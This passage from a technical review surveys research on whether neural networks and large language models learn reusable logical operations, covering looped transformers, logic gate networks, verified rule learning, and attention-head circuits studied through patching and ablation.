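Altabaa and colleagues also examined how a two-layer version of the block handles equations that add three variables. Attention in the first layer copies the variables' names to the position of the result. The second layer uses these names to find the earlier equations that produced the variables' values, and copies the values. Because it searches by name, it can find a value at any distance. The feedforward block then adds the values modulo 23, using waves such as cos(2πk(x + y + z)/23), where k is a whole number. This addition is specific to the modulus 23, much like that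 of the modular addition networks described earlier.

This network learned to look up values and do arithmetic, whereas Ito and colleagues' network had these operations partly built in. To learn them, this network needed the correct intermediate values during training, and someone must already have a correct procedure to produce those values.

### When repeated steps wear out

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied looped transformers that had neither discrete symbols nor feedback on intermediate steps. In their main task, the network receives a starting item and a row of relations, and must follow them one by one to the final item, much as one computes parity by updating it bit by bit. Training inputs had up to 12 tokens (a starting item and 11 relations).

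Two designs learned different methods. The first rereads the input on every pass and makes one pass per input token. It keeps the current item at a marker at the end of the input, and its attention moves forward one relation per pass. The second reads the input once and is trained with a random number of passes. Its intermediate items appear at successive positions in the sequence.

Both methods kept working beyond the training length. In the first design, Liang and colleagues replaced the state at the marker with the state from another input just before the network applied the 14th relation. In 95.2% of cases, the network then applied the original input's 14th relation to the other input's item, as expected if it reuses one general step.

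They also found that a state can contain the right information in a form that the network can't use. In the second design, an early item remained readable in 96.9% of cases after extra passes, but the network's average probability for the correct next item fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a fixed direction that marks the state as freshly computed raised the probability to 0.698. The first design has a similar signal that distinguishes relations it hasn't used yet from those it has finished with. The next step can therefore fail even when a probe reads the right item.

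These signals fade as inputs get longer. On 30-token inputs, the first design applied relations 12 to 19 correctly only 5.5% of the time. Copying in the marker's state from a 20-token version of the same input raised this to 83.6%, so the network could still apply the relations but its internal state had deteriorated. In the second design, average confidence in the intermediate items fell from 0.982 at step 5 to 0.713 at step 16 of a 29-step chain.

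Neither design reliably recovers from an error. If each step has a probability h of causing the first error, and no error is ever repaired, the chance that K steps are all right is

(1 − h)ᴷ

With h = 1%, this is about 90% for 11 steps and 37% for 100. The actual decline can be steeper, because h seems to rise with length.

The networks designed by Ito and colleagues and by Altabaa and colleagues prevent much of this deterioration by restoring exact symbols after every pass. Ito and colleagues' network also replaces finished operands with blanks, so it can't treat used tokens as unused. But Liang and colleagues did not test these features directly, since they didn't add them to their own networks.

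### Right answers without the intended steps

Some of Liang and colleagues' networks gave correct answers on longer inputs without representing all the intended intermediate values. In one task, each step multiplies the current number by a new one, adds 1 and takes the remainder after dividing by M. If M is 50 and the last multiplier is 25, the answer depends only on whether the previous number was odd or even, so the network can discard everything else about that number.

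When M is prime, a step keeps distinct numbers distinct unless it multiplies by 0. The first design worked on longer inputs for every non-prime M tested, but for only one of the three primes. The second failed for all three primes and worked for several of the non-prime values.

AND and XOR differ in the same way. A network that loses most of its earlier states could still handle long ANDs, because a single 0 makes the result 0, but it would get parity, the XOR of all the inputs, wrong.

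### Networks made of logic gates

Another approach makes every unit a logic gate. A two-input truth table has four rows, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. In a differentiable logic gate network, each unit starts as a mixture of all 16, with smooth formulas that also work between 0 and 1. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. A unit's output is

p₁f₁(a, b) + p₂f₂(a, b) + … + p₁₆f₁₆(a, b)

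where the f's are the smooth gates and the p's are adjustable proportions that add up to 1. After training, each unit keeps only its most heavily weighted gate. The finished network consists of ordinary digital logic and can run very efficiently on a chip.

Replacing a unit's mix of gates with a single gate can change its output. A unit that is 60% AND and 40% OR outputs 0.4 for the inputs 1 and 0, but outputs 0 once it is purely AND. In early work on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this replacement lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

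The connections in these networks are usually random and fixed. In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026) trained the connections as well, again by starting with a mixture of candidates and keeping the strongest. One layer of 8,000 gates recognised 98.45% of the MNIST digits, while an earlier network with fixed connections used 384,000 gates to reach 98.47%. Two layers of 8,000 gates reached 98.92%.

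With the usual learning rate, adding layers cut accuracy from 98% with one layer to 45% with three and 15% with six. Many units also turned into constant gates, which output the same value whatever their inputs and so block information. Mommen and colleagues kept training stable up to ten layers by raising the learning rate, using straight-through estimators and banning constant gates before the last layer. Training also requires far more connections than the finished circuit. If each of the 8,000 gates in a second layer can take its two inputs from any of the 8,000 gates in the first, that layer needs 128 million adjustable connections during training, of which 16,000 remain.

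Every gate in the finished network follows its truth table exactly, but this doesn't make the gate reusable. In the basic design, each gate is wired to two particular pixels or earlier gates, so the extra pixels in a larger image would have no connections. The MNIST accuracy was measured on images of the same size and kind as the training images, so it doesn't show whether the circuit has learned a rule that holds elsewhere. Each of the 16,000 gates is readable, but together they don't provide a readable explanation of what makes a digit a 7.

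### A circuit with a certificate

Ghoukasian and Kratsios's algorithm learns a formula in stages, then translates it into a ReLU network. It first compares training rows that differ in a single bit to estimate how often each bit affects the output. It keeps the K most influential bits, groups the rows that agree on them, and gives each group its majority output. A standard program called Espresso turns this smaller truth table into a short formula. The algorithm then learns a second formula that predicts where the first is wrong and joins the two with XOR, which reverses the first formula's answer wherever the second is true. It repeats this correction up to 20 times.

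The finished network comes with a certificate that identifies the group of units behind each gate. The certificate covers only inputs of 0 and 1, and further training of the network can invalidate it. The formula itself can still be wrong, as the results on randomly generated rules show:

| Input bits | Bits that matter | Training rows | K | Accuracy of certified circuit | Accuracy of Espresso on the full problem |
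|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 1,000 | 8 | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| 15 | 8 | 4,000 | 6 | 83.8% | 100% |
| 23 | 8 | 4,000 | 6 | 60.7% | 100% |
| 20 | 8 | all 1,048,576 | 6 | 91.8% | did not finish in three hours |

In the first case, K matches the number of bits that matter, and the algorithm did far better than a conventionally trained ReLU network, which scored 72.7%. In the third case, the 4,000 rows contain, for each bit, an average of only about one pair of rows that differ in that bit alone, so the algorithm can hardly identify which bits matter.

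In the last case, the circuit was wrong on about 8% of the test rows, even though it had seen every row in training. A conventional network trained on the same data made no errors, although its gates have no certificate.

Parity illustrates the main restriction. Suppose the output is the parity of eight bits and K is 6. In the complete truth table, exactly half of the rows that agree on any six of those bits have an output of 1, so every majority vote is a tie. The algorithm therefore learns nothing in the first round, even if it has correctly identified all eight bits as influential.

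### Proving that the learned rule is the intended one

Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, checked the rule as well as the gates. Their networks learned relations in family trees and graphs, such as whether a point is connected to a red one, from training examples containing 10 to 40 objects. A checker calculated bounds on the network's internal values for all possible inputs and extracted a logical formula from them. In one network, the output was about −8.4 for anyone without a father and 15.4 for anyone with one, which gives the formula "there is someone who is this person's father". The checker then tried to prove that the formula is equivalent to the intended rule on every finite family tree or graph.

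Verification succeeded for 74 of 100 training runs on the ten main tasks, found a counterexample for 13 and could not decide the other 13. Ordinary tests were less strict. Two networks for counting connections had made no errors in testing, but their formulas required at least one point in the graph not to be red, so both fail when every point is red, a case that had not come up in the tests.

Some networks reused earlier networks as components. One was trained to detect whether a path of at most six steps connects two points, using networks for paths of up to two and up to four steps. It joined these two in the opposite order from the intended formula, but the checker proved that both orders give the same result. Only 2 of 10 runs on this task passed, although average accuracy on the test labels was 97.56%.

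This kind of proof covers transfer to larger inputs, which tests on a limited range of sizes can't do. But it assumes exact arithmetic and doesn't account for rounding on real hardware. The researchers also chose the available operations, the number of steps and the earlier networks that each task could reuse. Above all, the checker must be given the intended rule in advance. In a smaller experiment, Hara and Watanabe replaced the checker with a search for errors on eight fixed graphs and fed the counterexamples it found back into training. The search accepted all ten networks trained to reverse the direction of connections, but two had learned the wrong rule.

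## Do large language models have reusable logical circuits?

Hara and Watanabe could check a network against the intended rule because they had chosen both the rule and the parts the network could use. Developers of a large language model choose neither, so any logic gates it contains would have formed during training on text, and researchers have to find them by patching and ablation.

The strongest language models of late 2026 solve hard mathematical problems, so the failures of small networks on parity or negated OR don't establish the limits of these models. But they could solve those problems without reusing a single AND unit in every one. Studies of internal computations use smaller models with public weights, and most examine how a model produces a single answer before it has written any reasoning.

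### Four kinds of attention head

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find logical circuits in large language models. In one of its problems, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true, and the question is whether C is true. The model has to write a short proof that starts with the fact that decides the answer, so the first word should be "A". Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B wrote correct proofs for 70–86% of the problems, although the two smaller models only had to handle OR.

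The researchers changed the question from C to E, which makes "D" the right first word, and patched activity between the two versions. Four kinds of attention head affected the answer:

1. Rule-locating heads attend from the queried variable to the rule that ends in it.
2. Mover heads carry this information to the end of the prompt.
3. Fact-processing heads attend to the relevant facts.
4. Decision heads attend to the variable that should begin the answer.

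In Gemma-2-9B, the circuit contained 13 heads. When the researchers froze all the other heads at their values from the other question, the right answer kept 94% of its usual lead over the wrong one. Freezing the fact-processing heads too cut this to 17%, and freezing any of the other three kinds instead made the model favour the wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B also reused their rule-locating and decision heads later in the proof, when writing out the rule.

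These heads find the right rule and the right fact, but finding them is not the same as computing OR. Both versions of a problem contain the same "or", so patching between them can't locate the part of the model that processes it. In Gemma-2-27B, the researchers also swapped "and" with "or" and found more heads that attend to these words and influence the answer. They found no strong evidence of such heads in Gemma-2-9B, but they tested that model only on OR problems.

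Three-layer transformers trained only on this task were nearly perfect at it, but their circuits were less modular and mixed the processing of facts with the writing of the proof.

### Eleven rules in four models

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 logical rules, including De Morgan's laws, double negation and distributivity. A typical prompt gives the facts "A is True, B is False", the expression C = (NOT A OR NOT B), and the query "C is". The model must immediately answer "True" or "False". Two-step problems define an intermediate variable, then combine it with another variable.

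Each of the 20,000 prompts has a partner with the opposite answer, usually because one fact is different. The researchers analysed only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs.

| Model | Accuracy, facts first | Both right, facts first | Both right, expression first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 75.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 76.6% | 52.8% |
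| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 38.4% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1% | 35.1% | 40.0% |

Some of the pairs analysed for Llama and Mistral are therefore probably lucky answers.

Chen and colleagues describe four mechanisms, the first of which they call staged computation. At each layer, they replaced the activity for the facts, the expression or the query with an average over the prompt. Replacing the activity for the facts did the most damage in early layers, for the expression in middle layers, and for the query in late layers. This order held in all four models, for one-step and two-step problems, and when the expression came before the facts.

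The second mechanism collects information at boundary tokens. The researchers copied activity from one prompt of a pair into the other, one token and one layer at a time. When the facts came first, copying restored the original answer mainly at the fact's truth value in early layers, at the last token of the expression in middle layers, and at the last token of the query in late layers. The first and last steps are unavoidable, since patching the first layer restores the input itself, and any transformer must eventually move its result to the place where it answers. The middle step is more informative, but the researchers could test it only with the facts first, because in the other order the expression comes before the changed fact and can't carry information about it.

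In the third mechanism, fact retrospection, the facts continue to affect the answer after the early layers. In the middle layers, the effect of patching moves from the truth values to later mentions of the variables, as if attention were looking up each variable's value. In Chen and colleagues' measurements, this was clear in Qwen3, weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral, although they call it universal across their models. In late layers, patching the truth values had more effect on harder problems (average correlation 0.45).

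### Removing the heads

In the fourth mechanism, attention heads specialise. Splitting heads attend to the commas between parts of the prompt, transmission heads move information within a part, and fact-retrieval heads attend back to the truth values. When the prompt gave the facts first, Qwen3-8B had 66 splitting heads, 129 transmission heads and 175 fact-retrieval heads, together about a third of all its heads.

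To test these roles, the researchers replaced the output of the most important heads of each kind with an average. The table shows the effect on Qwen3-14B with the facts first, measured as the change in the difference between the probability of the right answer and that of the wrong one, which can range from −1 to 1.

| Heads removed | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-retrieval | −0.24 | −0.37 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
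| Transmission | −0.34 | −0.43 | −0.51 | −0.72 |
| Splitting | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.21 | −0.39 |
| Mixture of all three | −0.39 | −0.53 | −0.62 | −0.81 |
| Random heads without a role | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 |

Removing 64 heads of mixed kinds lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 53.0%. The contrast with random heads is weaker evidence for the heads' roles than it looks, because the researchers first selected heads whose removal hurt performance, then sorted them by what they attend to, and took the random heads from outside that selection.

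Evidence for the division of labour was less clear in the other two model families. Removing eight selected heads of any kind lowered Llama's accuracy on the test prompts from 60.2% to about 55%, and removing more made no difference. Removing eight transmission heads lowered Mistral's accuracy from 99.4% to 45.2%, but removing random heads also lowered its accuracy.

Chen and colleagues extend Hong and colleagues' evidence for a staged organisation to many rules, both prompt orders and two-step problems. The newer results do not similarly support a compact circuit of a dozen heads, because Chen and colleagues classified hundreds, though on a different task and with a different method. Hong and colleagues also found that feedforward blocks mattered little for their problem, whereas ablating these blocks in the newer study produced the same three stages.

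Neither study identified a logic gate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the feedforward blocks compute, including whether the blocks carry out the Boolean operations. The same stages would appear whether a model had one OR gate for all expressions or a different one for each rule.

The models' accuracy gives some reason to doubt that they apply exact gates. Qwen3-14B scored 100% on De Morgan's laws but 54% on contradictions, built around p AND NOT p. On the excluded middle, built around p OR NOT p, it scored 86% when the prompt gave the facts first and 51% when it gave the expression first. These scores pool one-step and two-step problems, so they measure more than a single gate. But the order of a prompt doesn't change the truth table, so the drop from 86% to 51% must come from how the model parses the problem or applies the operation.

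### From tokens to roles and back

A reusable operation has to accept new symbols as inputs. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how models do this by having them complete an example that follows the ABA or ABB rule. Li and Webb later gave their own networks the same task. Given two complete examples made of random tokens, Llama-3.1 70B was right 95% of the time.

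The researchers found three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens of each example and mark the third one as an A or a B. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the earlier examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next. In late layers, retrieval heads find the token that this letter stands for in the unfinished example.

To separate roles from tokens, Yang and colleagues patched between ABA and ABB examples that end in the same token, as Li and Webb later did. Copying the output of the early heads at the third token, or of the middle heads at the end of the prompt, shifted the answer towards the other role. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the two tokens of the unfinished example. In this case, patching had an effect in late layers.

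Ablation supported all three stages. As the researchers removed heads of any one kind, starting with the most important, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the least important heads in the same layers instead, the probability reached zero only after almost all of the model's heads were gone. A decoder trained to identify the rule from the first two kinds of head was more than 98% accurate on entirely new tokens. The heads' outputs still contained some information about the particular tokens, so the roles account for only part of those outputs.

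The researchers found all three kinds of head in the other Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models they tested, but not reliably in GPT-2, which did poorly on the task. The three stages also appeared when models continued letter patterns or completed verbal analogies, but they did not always involve the same heads. Heads that mattered for the ABA and ABB rules tended to matter for letter patterns too, while correlations involving verbal analogies were low or even negative, including between antonym and synonym analogies. Networks trained from scratch can also combine the first stage with a different way of applying the rule. Li and Webb's networks did this by gradually rotating the final position's activity from layer to layer.

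This is the best evidence that language models have internal operations that work for any symbol. But that operation tests for sameness, and the experiments did not check whether one mechanism for NOT works in front of AND, OR and XOR, a test that Langedijk and colleagues' small transformers failed.

### Circuits that share parts

If a model reuses operations, the circuits for related tasks should overlap. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tested this in a transformer with about 58 million weights, trained on ten string operations and combinations of them. The operations include "repeat", which writes a string twice, and "swap", which exchanges its first and last symbols. They found a circuit for each operation, then tested each circuit on the other operations, with everything outside the circuit replaced by average values.

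| Circuit found for | Copy | Repeat | Reverse | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 99% | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| Repeat | 90% | 86% | 12% | 21% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Swap | 65% | 0% | 27% | 94% |

Repeating is copying twice, and the circuit for repeating can also copy. The copying circuit cannot repeat, so whatever makes the network start again must lie outside it. Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits using set operations, such as a union, which keeps every unit in either circuit. The resulting circuits account for operations that the original ones do not.

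Such combinations do not by themselves show that tasks share a mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed examples of two unrelated tasks and searched for one circuit. They measured its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

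In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. A circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Of its connections, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits and 70% belonged to just one, so it mostly combined two separate mechanisms. The 94% that Hong and colleagues measured is therefore compatible with a circuit that contains several mechanisms for different prompts.

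### The same task in another format

Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of a single task and tested whether a circuit found on one version remained faithful on another. They compared 136 pairs of versions in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Circuits transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with one of two or more names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
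| Finding the object in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

If one version's circuit works on another version but the reverse fails, the first circuit may contain the second, so most of these results don't prove that the model uses separate mechanisms. Some circuits, however, were much less faithful on the other version. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task and 0.27 on retrieving the eighth.

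Milder changes tend to alter circuits less. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of data did. Findings on subject-verb agreement are mixed. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), copying a circuit's activity between sentence types mostly controlled the verb as well as copying within one type did, but activity from the simplest sentences did not transfer well to the others. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports two distinct groups of sentence types in GPT-2 Small, and a case where a patch meant to favour plural verbs favoured singular ones.

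Differences between circuits can also predict errors. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on problems such as 44 + 22, written in digits and in words. The median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. They identified the 1% of feedforward units that contributed most to each model's answers in each format, whether those answers were right or wrong. Models whose units for English overlapped more with their units for digits were more accurate in English (r = 0.75).

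The same relationship held for individual problems. When a model barely used its units for digits on a problem written in words, it was almost always wrong, and when it used them more, it was right more often but still made many mistakes. De Varda and colleagues note that shared units don't establish a shared algorithm, because the study did not determine what the units compute.

### Brackets around NOT

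Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, made a similar comparison for logical expressions in phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights. He measured how much removing each connection raised the error, ranked all the connections by this increase instead of choosing a subset, and compared the rankings for different kinds of expression.

Brackets never change the value of an expression that contains only NOT and a truth value. For example, "not not True" and "not (not True)" are both true. But phi-1.5 had significantly different rankings for expressions with and without brackets, and adding brackets reduced its performance by 40%. The model therefore probably doesn't have a NOT gate that it applies reliably in both formats.

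The rankings differed too for expressions that also contain AND or OR, but the model's accuracy on them stayed about the same. Sun considers a difference appropriate here because brackets can change the result. For example, "not True and False" is false, while "not (True and False)" is true. Comparing circuits alone therefore did not predict where the model would fail, and Sun also had to decide beforehand which expressions should use the same circuit.

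Different rankings also don't rule out a shared gate. The model has to process the brackets before it can negate anything, so an exact NOT gate would need different inputs in the two formats, and the extra steps would alter the ranking even if the gate stayed the same. Swapping the value NOT receives between a bracketed and an unbracketed expression (an interchange intervention) could test this more directly.
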